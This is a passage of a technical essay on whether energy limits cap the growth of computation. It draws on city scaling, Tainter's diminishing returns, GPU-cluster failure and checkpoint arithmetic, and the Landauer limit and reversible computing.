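| Road surface, Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 | × 1.78 |
| Length of electrical cables, Germany, 2002 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.92 | × 1.83 |
| Household electricity, Germany, 2002 | 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.06 | × 2.00 |
| Total electricity, Germany, 2002 | 1.07 | 1.03 to 1.11 | × 2.10 |
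| Economic output, Germany, 2003 | 1.13 | 1.03 to 1.23 | × 2.19 |
| New patents, US, 2001 | 1.27 | 1.25 to 1.29 | × 2.41 |

Bettencourt and colleagues sort such quantities into three groups by how they scale with a city's population. Infrastructure has an exponent of around 0.8, because more people share each road and cable. Household needs have an exponent close to 1. The exponents for wages, patents and other products of social contact range from about 1.1 to 1.3, as do those for serious crimes and new AIDS cases.

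Total electricity use is the nearest of these measures to the power in premise 1. Its exponent is 1.07, so a city 1,000 times larger uses 62% more electricity per person. If a system's upkeep scaled the same way, 1,000 times as much power would raise its maximum size only about 640 times. Some of the excess comes from power lines, where losses from electrical resistance have an exponent of 1.11. Bettencourt and colleagues take this as a sign that the distribution network is less efficient than it could be.

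But total electricity use is a poor measure of upkeep, because it includes the factories and offices that make large cities productive. In Germany, economic output has a higher scaling exponent than electricity use. Taken at face value, this means a city ten times larger uses about 13% less electricity per euro of output. The intervals overlap, so the true difference could be zero, but the data do not show that a larger city needs more electricity to do the same amount of work.

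Emissions show a similar pattern. Fragkias and colleagues (2013) found that carbon dioxide emissions from American metropolitan areas between 1999 and 2008 rose roughly in proportion to population, so emissions per person were similar in large and small cities. The exponent also depends on where a city's boundary is drawn. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*, a study of materials and greenhouse gas emissions in the United States, reports that including a city's thinly populated fringe often moves exponents below 1 closer to 1. It also notes that studies of cities over time often find a shift from economies of scale to growth that uses more resources, because new building tends to happen at the edges. An exponent calculated from many cities in one year may therefore be a bad guide to what one city will need as it grows.

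### Tainter and diminishing returns

Societies have come to use far more energy per person as they have become more complex. Chaisson estimates this use at roughly 0.2 kilowatts for hunter-gatherers, 0.6 for early farmers, 1.6 in industrial societies two centuries ago and 12.5 in developed countries today. These figures include heating, travel and all other uses, so only part of the increase goes towards keeping society organised.

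Joseph Tainter, the anthropologist whose work supports premise 1, offers a reason for some of that increase. Societies often respond to problems such as invasions, bad harvests and rebellions by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules. These additions need energy and labour for as long as they last. People tend to start with solutions that work well and need few resources, so each further addition brings less benefit for the energy and labour it uses. Eventually a society needs more of both just to maintain its current condition, and has little in reserve for the next crisis.

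Tainter's main example is Rome. Conquest paid for itself at first, because the treasure of one defeated kingdom helped to finance the next campaign. Once expansion slowed, Rome had to pay for its army, roads and officials mostly out of each year's harvests. Emperors who ran short of money put less silver in the coins, which went from nearly pure under Augustus to a few per cent silver by about 270. Diocletian and Constantine then restored order with a larger army, a larger bureaucracy and the taxes to support them. In Tainter's view, this preserved what Rome already had but added no territory or wealth, and it wore down the farmers who paid for it. The western empire fell in the fifth century.

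The main objection to Tainter's account is that the eastern half of the empire had much the same institutions and lasted until 1453. If the east bore a similar burden of complexity and survived, that burden cannot by itself explain the fall of the west. Tainter's account does cover the east, which lost about half of its territory in the seventh century and survived by simplifying its army and government. But this happened about two hundred years after the west fell, and historians also point to the east's greater wealth and more defensible position. There is also no agreed measure of Roman complexity, so nobody can plot the curve of falling returns and check where the empire stood on it.

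Tainter's argument also concerns a different quantity from the exponents above, because diminishing returns describe the benefits of complexity, while γ describes its upkeep. Suppose that the upkeep of a bureaucracy is proportional to its size, while its benefits grow as the square root of its size. A bureaucracy four times as large then needs four times the upkeep but provides only twice the benefit. Expansion eventually stops being worthwhile, even though the society could still support it. This limit is economic, and it moves whenever a new source of energy makes complexity easier to maintain, as coal and oil did for modern Europe.

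### What carries over to computers

Some of the accounting applies to any machine. Power used to run existing chips is not available for new ones, and the condition that γ must exceed β holds whether N counts cells, people or processors. The biological exponents are much harder to transfer to machines, because they depend on how animals are built.

An animal's food has to supply the energy both to keep it alive and to build new tissue, so growth ends when upkeep takes the whole supply. A data centre, by contrast, gets its chips from a factory that uses its own electricity, and the owner can expand a site that has no spare power by paying for another connection. Upkeep and growth compete for the same energy only at the scale of the planet, where factories and data centres share one total supply.

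An animal also cannot replace its basic design. It keeps the same heart and branching system of vessels for life, and replaces old cells with new ones of the same kind. Even evolution has worked within narrow limits. Making a gram of tissue costs about 2,600 joules in single-celled organisms and between 2,700 and 9,500 in young mammals, according to Ilker and colleagues, who attribute the wider similarities in metabolism to a cell chemistry that all life shares. Computer engineers are not bound to an inherited design. They replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, which accounts for much of the power saved between ENIAC and the laptop. Operators can replace every processor in a building with a more efficient model while the building stays in use.

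Cities fall between these cases. They can replace their power stations and cables, but their streets last for centuries and their residents need roughly as much food as their ancestors did. A computing network has fewer fixed needs than a city. Its owners can add power lines as they add machines, so its power supply can grow roughly in proportion to its size until it reaches the limit of the planet's total supply. After that, the network can grow only if each unit of computing needs less power to maintain.

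## The cost of upkeep in very large computers

The case for a low energy ceiling is much stronger if the upkeep exponent γ is well above 1 for computers. Nobody appears to have measured γ for whole computers, but engineers publish figures for a large computer's main uses of power besides calculation: cooling, moving data, replacing failed parts and correcting errors.

Size is better measured here by useful work than by the number of chips, because chips still draw power while they wait for other chips or repeat lost work. A machine needs N chips to do the useful work of W chips that never fail or wait. The value of γ is 1 if N rises in proportion to W, and above 1 if doubling W takes more than twice as many chips.

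### Cooling and power conversion

A data centre loses some electricity while converting it to the voltages that servers need, and uses more to run fans, pumps and chillers. Operators track this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power entering the building divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1 means no overhead, and a PUE of 1.5 means that each watt reaching the equipment requires another half watt of overhead.

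The average power usage effectiveness of data centers, which is their total energy use divided by the energy used by their computing equipment, fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 by 2014, after operators made the easy improvements, such as keeping hot and cold air apart. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 in 2026. Progress since 2014 has been slow and has come mostly from new buildings, many of which reach 1.3 or lower.

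That average gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant one. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights facilities in proportion to their size, which lowers the average to 1.36. The overhead per watt of computing is then 31% lower, which suggests an exponent slightly below 1. Size may not be the cause, since the largest sites also tend to be new, and some sites save electricity by evaporating water, which PUE does not count. The advantage is also limited, because PUE cannot fall below 1. Even perfect cooling and power conversion would save a site with a PUE of 1.36 only 26% of its electricity. After that, this part of the upkeep would grow in proportion to the computing.

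### Moving data

The traffic inside a machine could in principle grow roughly with the square of the number of parts, because any two parts might exchange data. Large AI systems avoid this by combining data as it travels.

In a typical training run, several groups of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) each hold a copy of the model and process different data. Each group works out a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the model's numbers, and the groups then add their gradients together. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this with a ring. Each of N groups divides its gradient into N portions and passes one portion at a time to its neighbour, for 2N − 2 steps. Each group therefore sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of its gradient, which is 1.83 times for 12 groups and 1.998 times for 1,000, so total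 traffic grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of groups. The number of steps also grows with N, which adds delay.

Distance strengthens the case for a higher exponent. The width of a machine spread over flat ground grows as the square root of N. If every device sent a steady flow of data to randomly chosen partners, and each bit took energy in proportion to the distance it travelled, the power for moving data would grow as N^1.5. Engineers avoid this by keeping most traffic local. In Meta's cluster, a message between two buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack, so Salpekar and colleagues keep each copy of the model inside one building and exchange only gradients between buildings. A computation that could not be divided this way would have a higher exponent.

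### Failures and checkpoints

In most training runs, all the chips must work in step, so when one fails, the others stop too. Operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, so that after a failure they can resume from the latest one instead of starting over.

Suppose that a machine has N devices with a mean life of m hours each. Some device then fails every m/N hours on average. Saving a checkpoint takes δ hours, and the machine works for τ hours between saves. Saving uses up a share δ/τ of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which adds a share τN/(2m), so

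lost share = δ/τ + τN/(2m).

Frequent saves increase the first term and infrequent saves increase the second. The sum is smallest when τ = √(2δm/N), which gives

lost share = √(2δN/m).

A machine with four times as many devices therefore loses twice as large a share of its time.

Meta published unusually full records of one run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, which is an average of one unexpected stop every 3.1 hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the exact number of GPUs as 16,384, so m was about 50,700 hours, or 5.8 years. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops (35%, although Meta's table prints 30.1%), GPU memory caused 72, software bugs 54 and network equipment 35. The 5.8 years therefore covers failures of a GPU and its share of the surrounding hardware and software.

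If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the formula gives a best interval of 19 minutes between saves, with 10.4% of time lost. Meta reports a similar result, with more than 90% of time useful, although operators typically save only every 30 minutes, according to *FFTrainer* (2025).

The loss eventually cancels the gain from adding devices. Useful work is

W = N × (1 − √(2δN/m)),

which peaks at N = 2m/(9δ), where the machine loses two-thirds of its time. With the Llama 3 failure rate and one-minute saves, the peak comes at about 676,000 GPUs, which do the useful work of 225,000. Beyond that size, every added GPU would reduce the output. This would be a true ceiling on computation, and more electricity would not raise it.

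However, the formula is only a first-order approximation, and it fails near the peak. It assumes that failures are rare compared with checkpoints, but at 676,000 GPUs a failure comes every 4.5 minutes and the best interval between saves is 3 minutes. A fuller calculation lets failures strike at random, including during a save. With M = m/N for the time between failures, it gives

useful share = τ / (M × (e^((τ+δ)/M) − 1)).

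For the Llama 3 run, the two formulas give useful shares that differ by less than half a percentage point. At 676,000 GPUs, the fuller formula gives a useful share of 47% instead of 33%. It also moves the peak to about 2.4 million GPUs, where only 20% of the time is useful.

Both formulas leave out restart time. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, project that a machine with 600,000 GPUs would fail every five minutes and could need more than an hour to restart each time, because the chips must set up their connections again. Suppose restart time grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, as rN. If we ignore checkpoints, the useful share is about 1/(1 + rN²/m), and useful work peaks at N = √(m/r). If a restart takes an hour at 600,000 GPUs, the peak is at only 174,000 GPUs, which do the work of 87,000. Some companies already train on 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs, so this is a practical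 problem for them.

The mean life m also varies. A 1,024-GPU job at Meta failed every 7.9 hours, according to *TrainMover* (2024), which makes m only 11 months. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, which makes m 9.5 years at eight GPUs per server. That job had 95% to 97% useful time on twice as many GPUs as Llama 3, partly because Meta had learned to find and remove bad GPUs sooner. Better hardware and faster repairs lowered the coefficient a from the first section, but this does not show that γ is low.

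### Working through failures

The surest way to lower γ is to stop making every chip wait when one fails. Salpekar and colleagues did this at Meta by dividing a cluster of 98,304 GPUs into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts. The other groups continue, and the restarted group copies the current model from them.

The team estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart in full, so it does useful work 44% of the time. They estimate that dividing the GPUs into separate groups raises this to 80%, based on a single short test in which they shut down one group. (Their printed formula contains 11/18, but the result requires 11/12.) The 80% figure assumes that all the groups stall for only three minutes per failure. In the test, the groups stalled for about three minutes when one failed and another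 100 seconds when it rejoined, which gives about 72% by the same method. The team traced 90 seconds of the stall to two faults and planned to repeat the test after correcting them.

The 18-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with Meta's experience running a job on 32,000 GPUs. At that job's failure rate per server, 100,000 GPUs would have one failure about every 50 minutes. Even if each failure required a full restart, 80% of the time would still be useful, and the problem would be much milder than the paper suggests.

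Google went further by letting the groups run at their own speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each group trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. Each group sends a small part of its copy at a time to a central program, which combines the parts that have arrived and sends the result back. If a group fails, the program leaves it out until it recovers.

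Douillard and colleagues simulated this for machines of up to 2.4 million chips. They assumed that chips last only one year on average and that restarts take tens of seconds. The useful work in the table is the useful share in their results multiplied by the number of chips. In the middle column, the machine has a single group but can continue without failed chips after a pause to reorganise.

| Chips | Any failure stops all | One group, drops failed chips | 16 independent groups |
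|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 108,000 | 132,000 | 149,000 |
| 600,000 | 228,000 | 414,000 | 576,000 |
| 2,400,000 | 432,000 | 960,000 | 2,064,000 |
| Implied γ | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.05 |

The last row assumes that power is proportional to the number of chips. In the first column, 16 times as many chips do only 4 times the useful work, so γ is 2, which strongly supports the argument for an energy ceiling. But the same chips with the same failure rate have a γ of 1.05 when they run as 16 groups, so the exponent depends mostly on how engineers organise the machine.

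To test whether models trained this way learn as much, Douillard and colleagues also trained real models on thousands of chips while simulating the failures of a much larger machine. At the failure rate expected for 1.2 million chips, a model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tests when trained in eight groups and 69.7 when trained in one. On image tests, the averages were 58.6 and 59.4, respectively. The share of time spent on useful work was 88% with eight groups and 58% with one.

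They also give a rule of thumb that a machine with M groups has the same useful share as a single-group machine with 1/M as many chips. If engineers added groups in proportion to chips, the useful share would stay constant as the machine grew, and γ would be exactly 1. This is difficult because every group needs enough memory for the whole model. Salpekar and colleagues wanted many small groups to keep the useful share high, but settled on 10 to 20. It is also unknown whether a model would learn as well with thousands of groups as with eight.

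### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A chip that stops is easier to deal with than one that keeps running and gives wrong answers. If the chance of an error rises with the number of parts, a big enough machine might never finish a calculation correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on this problem in 1952, when computers had thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes.

One remedy is to run several copies of each part and take a majority vote, but the part that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and added more unreliable parts to restore the majority after each step. He showed that the whole machine can be as reliable as its designer likes if each part's error rate is below a threshold.

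The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the machine's size, a result that later mathematicians proved rigorously. The reason is that extra copies reduce errors exponentially. Suppose that a bundle of R copies fails with probability e^(−kR), where k depends on how reliable each copy is. A machine with n bundles then has a chance of failure of at most n × e^(−kR). To keep this below a target p, it needs

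R = ln(n/p) / k.

If the target is one failure in 1,000 and the machine grows a trillionfold, from a million bundles to a million trillion, each bundle needs only 2.3 times as many copies. The total number of parts therefore grows as about the 1.03 power of the number of bundles.

This gives premise 1 a little support, since a larger machine does need more parts for each unit of reliable work. But the increase is too slow for unreliable parts alone to impose a low limit, though even a small machine may need many extra parts. Von Neumann's scheme needed thousands of copies of each part. Modern memory needs far less redundancy because it uses codes that detect and repair errors. Such a code can correct any single wrong bit in a 64-bit word with 7 extra bits, and in a 1,024-bit word with 11.

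Lee and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole groups of GPUs. With ordinary replication, 20 copies of every piece of work take 20 times the computation. In their scheme, each group is also assigned pieces that belong to other groups, but processes only as many of these as the machine needs to cover for failed groups. In simulations, this takes two to three times the normal computation even when each piece is assigned to 20 groups. That is still far more overhead than Google's independent groups have, but each training step produces exactly the result it would have without failures.

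The mathematics assumes that parts fail independently, but sometimes they do not. Extra copies do not help if they all share the same fault. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, for example, a bug in the software built into the storage drives disabled a growing number of them.

### Distance

The far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, and light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A signal therefore takes at least 100 milliseconds to get there and 200 milliseconds to make the round trip. Better engineering could not cut the one-way time below 67 milliseconds, which is how long light in a vacuum would take over the same route.

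Many kinds of work can tolerate the delay. Computers on different continents can answer separate questions, render separate frames of a film or test separate drug molecules without waiting for one another. But a weather simulation can't calculate the next step for a region until it has the results from neighbouring regions. A calculation that needs 1,000 exchanges in sequence, each from one side of the world to the other, waits 100 seconds for signals, however fast the processors are.

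Training a language model involves both kinds of work. The chips that share one copy of the model exchange data constantly, so they have to be close together, but separate copies communicate much less often. A training step on Meta's cluster takes about 20 seconds, so adding one round trip to the far side of the world would lengthen it by only 1%.

The amount of data is often a bigger problem than the delay. A model with 12 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes 38 seconds to send over a link of 5 gigabits per second. Douillard and colleagues reduce the load by dividing the model into 24 parts and sending one part per step. Each part would take 1.6 seconds on that link. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That model is small by current standards, and the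 most closely connected parts of the largest training runs still need purpose-built sites, according to the newsletter Data Center Richness. Even so, a planet-wide computer could train one model without being one closely connected machine.

### Planet-sized computers

The most thorough study of these limits is Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the paper on "Jupiter brains" from the first section. A Jupiter brain is a computer the size of a planet or larger. Sandberg measures how much delay matters with a ratio:

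S = length / (signal speed × time per operation).

S is the number of operations that each part could complete while a signal crosses the machine. For a human brain, Sandberg takes a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a cycle time of 0.001 seconds, so S is 1. For a microprocessor of 1999, S was between 0.001 and 0.01. A worldwide network of processors that each complete a billion cycles per second would have an S of 100 million if every cycle needed a result from the far side of the world. If its parts exchanged results only every 20 seconds, S would be 0.005, which is within the range for the 1999 microprocessor.

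Sandberg also calculates that a mind could be up to 30,000 kilometres across and still think at human speed, because human thought as a whole operates on a timescale of about a tenth of a second. The Earth is less than half that wide. He suggests that larger minds could work as brains do, with fast local parts doing most of the processing and slower parts directing them.

Gravity is not a serious obstacle to building a computer the size of the Earth. Sandberg estimates that a solid sphere of diamond would hold up against its own weight to a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, compared with 6,371 for the Earth. Halving the density doubles the maximum radius and quadruples the mass.

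Heat is much more restrictive. A solid ball produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface. If it produces P watts in every cubic metre and can survive a surface temperature of T, its largest possible radius is

r = 3σT⁴ / P,

where σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 600 kelvin, which is hot enough to melt lead nearly, the limit is 22 kilometres for a ball that produces 1 watt per cubic metre. Brain tissue produces about 14,000 watts per cubic metre, so a solid ball that worked as hard as a brain would reach 600 kelvin at a radius of only 1.5 metres. A ball the size of the Earth could produce no more than about 0.003 watts per cubic metre.

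This limit does tighten with size, because the power each cubic metre can use falls in inverse proportion to the radius. But it applies to solid balls, which Sandberg calls the worst possible shape. Cooling fluid could carry the heat to large radiators, or the computer could be built as many separate pieces. The astronomer Jason Wright told IEEE Spectrum (2024) that a planet-scale computer probably could not be a solid ball because it would get too hot. The magazine describes a swarm of separate machines orbiting the Sun as the better design. Spreading the parts out makes them easier to cool but lengthens the delays between them, so the best design depends on how often they need to communicate. Data centres are already spread over the Earth's surface and release their heat into the air and water.

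Sandberg does expect large computers to need energy for upkeep, including repairs and error correction. He finds that the heat from correcting random thermal errors grows in proportion to the number of bits (an exponent of 1) and falls exponentially as designers make each bit more stable. Doubling the energy barrier that holds a bit in place squares its already tiny chance of flipping. He judges the energy needs of upkeep overall to be "relatively modest", which is nearly the opposite of what premise 1 requires.

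### The effort of managing complicated systems

People who doubt that computers can keep growing often have in mind another kind of upkeep, the work of understanding and repairing complicated software. This work may well grow faster than the system does. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, corrupted numbers caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the fault had changed only 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters. More than half of the operators in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues have trouble finding qualified staff.

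But this effort takes mainly skilled labour and time, and very little power. Suppose that 1,000 engineers look after a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and that we count all the power they use, at home and at work, as part of the cluster's consumption. At Chaisson's figure of 12.5 kilowatts per person in developed countries, the engineers add 12.5 megawatts, while the GPUs alone, at 700 watts each, draw 70 megawatts.

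Maintenance work also doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of failures. During the Llama 3 run, software handled nearly all of the 466 interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. A company may still find a larger system too difficult or expensive to manage. This is the kind of diminishing return Tainter describes, and a bigger power supply would do little to change it.

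## The least energy a computation needs

The energy argument requires a lower limit on the coefficient a, the power that each unit of work takes. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found one in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.693.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

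A box with a partition across the middle and a single gas molecule inside can store one bit. The molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, whichever side it started on.

To do this, take out the partition, so that the molecule can wander through the whole volume V. Then push a piston slowly in from the right until it has swept half the box, and put the partition back. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, and the ideal gas law gives its pressure as kT/v when the volume is v. The work needed to go from V down to V/2 is

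W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2.

A gas molecule's average energy depends only on temperature. The temperature has not changed, so the molecule has no more energy on average than before, and all the work has left the box as heat.

A cleverer design could not avoid this. Erasure takes the bit from two equally likely states to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, and releasing heat Q adds Q/T to the entropy of the surroundings, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. Someone who already knew where the molecule was could move it without releasing heat, but that knowledge would take up another memory, which would then need erasing.

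At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit in 2012 with a microscopic bead that could rest in either of two wells. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) reports that the team approached the limit as they slowed the erasure down.

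### What current machines achieve

A chip's peak efficiency is its maximum speed divided by its rated power. Sustained efficiency, which is always lower, is the work a machine completes on a real task divided by the electricity it uses.

The best sustained efficiency figures come from supercomputers solving a standard problem in 64-bit arithmetic. KAIROS in Toulouse was the most efficient machine in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026), and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that it still led in November. The much larger El Capitan in California performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 29.7 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

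Most published efficiency figures for AI chips are peak values. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates one for the H100, a widely used AI chip, and NVIDIA gives specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule for sustained AI work, to allow for cooling, data movement and idle time.

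| Machine | Bits per number | Kind of figure | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 64 | sustained | 6.1 × 10^10 |
| KAIROS | 64 | sustained | 7.3 × 10^10 |
| Typical AI hardware | 16 or fewer | sustained (assumed) | 10^12 |
| H100 chip | 16 | peak | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Rubin site | 16 | peak | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Rubin site | 8 | peak | 7 × 10^12 |
| Rubin site | 4 | peak | 2 × 10^13 |

Sharma's assumption is plausible for 8-bit work, where it is 14% of the Rubin site's peak, but optimistic for 16-bit work, where it is 63%. Moving data accounts for much of the shortfall from peak. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of a 16-bit operation, so a chip is efficient only when it reuses each number many times.

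Efficiency also depends heavily on how many bits each number has. A simple multiplier for n-bit numbers needs about n² gates, so 4-bit arithmetic needs about a sixteenth as much circuitry as 16-bit arithmetic. The Rubin site performs 12.5 times as many operations per joule at 4 bits as at 16. At 16 bits it is barely more efficient than the H100, although its figure includes the power of the whole site and the H100's includes only the chip. Numbers cannot be shorter than one bit, so this source of improvement is nearly exhausted.

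Energy efficiency now improves more slowly than the doubling every 1.57 years that Sandberg described. Gurses cites a doubling time of about 2.6 years since 2000. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds a doubling about every two years for AI chips. The chip industry's roadmap projects that the energy of one switching event will fall from 0.65 femtojoules in 2023 to 0.33 in 2033. That is an improvement of only 7% a year, so designers would have to get any faster gains from something other than the switches.

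The three leading machines on the Green500 share one design, so comparing them also gives some evidence about the upkeep exponent γ. ROMEO-2025 does 3.2 times the work of KAIROS and uses 3.3 times the power, which gives a γ of about 1.03. But the third machine is between them in size and less efficient than either, so the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences between the sites.

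### How far away the limit is

One FLOP erases many bits, so the maximum number of FLOP per joule is lower than the 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a joule allows. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result discards at least eight bits, and the steps in between discard more. Forethought rounds the total to 10 erasures per FLOP, which puts the maximum at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. That is 6.5 orders of magnitude above current peak efficiency, which is roughly 10^13 FLOP per joule. Assuming only one erasure per FLOP would raise the gap to 7.5 orders of magnitude.

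This is the best available estimate of the distance to the Landauer limit, although Forethought presents it as a rough research note. It starts from peak efficiency. The gap from Sharma's sustained figure is 7.5 orders of magnitude, but part of that gap comes from waiting and cooling, which better chips alone would not remove.

Gurses instead measures the gap for a single logic gate and finds that its switching energy is 5.4 orders of magnitude above the limit at room temperature. That energy has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, when the switches were vacuum tubes. The gap per gate is smaller than Forethought's gap per FLOP mainly because a real chip switches many more gates per operation than the ideal minimum.

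The smallest gaps come from assuming that nearly every transistor erases a bit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) puts the end of the efficiency trend 15 to 60 years away, and its pessimistic case assumes that each computation erases one bit for each of a chip's 4.3 billion transistors. This counts the same transistors many times, because such a chip completes many computations in each clock cycle.

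A working computer would probably have to use more energy than the Landauer limit, because its switches must be reliable. The chance that thermal noise flips a switch with an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). If E is only kT ln 2, that chance is one half. To complete N operations without an error, a switch needs a barrier of about kT ln N, which is 71 kT for 5 × 10^30 operations. If it loses that energy each time it switches, ten erasures take 2.9 × 10^-18 joules, and the gap from today's peak shrinks to about 4.5 orders of magnitude. Slower switches could avoid some of this loss.

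Even 4.5 orders of magnitude of room makes a large difference to the energy argument. If upkeep grows in proportion to size (γ = 1), using all of it would raise the ceiling about 30,000-fold at the same power. If γ were 2, the ceiling would rise only 180-fold.

### Ordinary silicon stops sooner

Nearly all current processors use CMOS, a way of building logic from pairs of silicon transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate its maximum efficiency by adding the energy lost in switches and in wires:

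E = Q × N + c × L × N × V².

Q is the energy lost per switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch charges one wire. The wires have capacitance c per metre, average length L and voltage V.

Mid-range estimates for 4-bit arithmetic are 300 switches at 1.7 × 10^-19 joules each, or 5.2 × 10^-17 joules in total. The wires lose about the same amount of energy. Their capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, so most savings there would have to come from shorter distances and lower voltages. Cutting the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would reduce the loss 49-fold, but at very low voltages there is little difference between a transistor's on and off states.

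Letting every input vary, Ho and colleagues estimate a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. This is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, after adjusting for its longer numbers, and 235 times the Rubin site's peak 4-bit efficiency. If efficiency rose 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take 16 years. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, and it leaves out optical links, analogue circuits and chips that compute inside their memory. Because it is a forecast for one technology, it supports a slowdown much better than a permanent ceiling.

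### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A controlled-NOT gate leaves the first of two bits unchanged and flips the second if the first is 1. It loses no information, because applying it again restores the original pair.

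Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, then runs backwards to return its working memory to the starting state without erasing anything. This roughly doubles the number of steps and takes extra memory.

The circuits must also recover their electrical energy. Charging a wire of capacitance C abruptly to voltage V wastes CV²/2 in its resistance R. Charging it evenly over a much longer time t wastes only

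E = (RC/t) × CV²,

so a circuit that switches ten times more slowly loses a tenth as much energy per operation. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. Gurses finds no minimum energy per logical operation for such machines. They still pay the Landauer limit for erased outputs and errors, so the floor under a never disappears entirely, but it no longer rises with every step of the calculation.

If energy per operation is proportional to speed f, N devices draw power in proportion to N × f², and their total output is proportional to N × f. With fixed power, output therefore grows as the square root of N, so a tenfold gain takes 100 times as many devices, each running at a tenth of the speed. A planet short of power could keep increasing its output this way, but it would need far more chips, and tasks with many sequential steps would take longer.

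Leakage also limits how slowly a circuit can usefully run. Ho and colleagues cite modern transistors that leak about 1.3 × 10^-13 watts each, so each one loses energy equal to the Landauer limit every 22 nanoseconds. Below about 45 million cycles per second, leakage alone would exceed the energy that reversible logic is meant to save. At their lowest leakage estimates for future transistors, losing that much energy would take between 10 and 60 microseconds.

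Correcting errors need not take much energy in principle. If one operation in a million fails and each correction erases 100 bits, the average is a ten-thousandth of the Landauer limit per operation. In practice, correction has so far taken far more. Quantum computers use reversible gates, but Google's 105-qubit Willow chip resets 48 of its qubits every 1.1 microseconds to remove errors. Gurses estimates that each reset takes 6 × 10^-4 joules, or 2 × 10^17 times the limit, based on a power estimate for an earlier chip's apparatus. Google did not build Willow to save energy, but the chip shows that reversible gates alone do not make a computer efficient.

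In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing was developing a silicon chip that recovers some of the energy its arithmetic circuits use, though this is far from a reversible AI processor. Ho and colleagues exclude adiabatic designs from their forecast because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially, partly to keep signals correctly timed. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* argues that, in the long run, logically reversible computation on adiabatic circuits is the only way past the Landauer limit.

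Quantum mechanics also limits speed. The Margolus–Levitin theorem allows at most about 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule a device contains, and Bremermann's bound allows about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. Neither limit matters here, because both concern energy a machine can keep and reuse, and both are about thirty orders of magnitude above the speeds of current computers.

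### Colder machines

Since the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, a computer at 3 kelvin could in principle erase a bit with a hundredth of the energy it needs at 300. On Earth, a refrigerator then has to move the heat to surroundings at about 300 kelvin. Moving heat Q from a cold temperature T_c to a warmer one T_h takes work of at least Q × (T_h/T_c − 1). Adding this to the original kT_c ln 2 gives

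kT_c ln 2 × T_h/T_c = kT_h ln 2,

which is the limit at the warmer temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator only breaks even.

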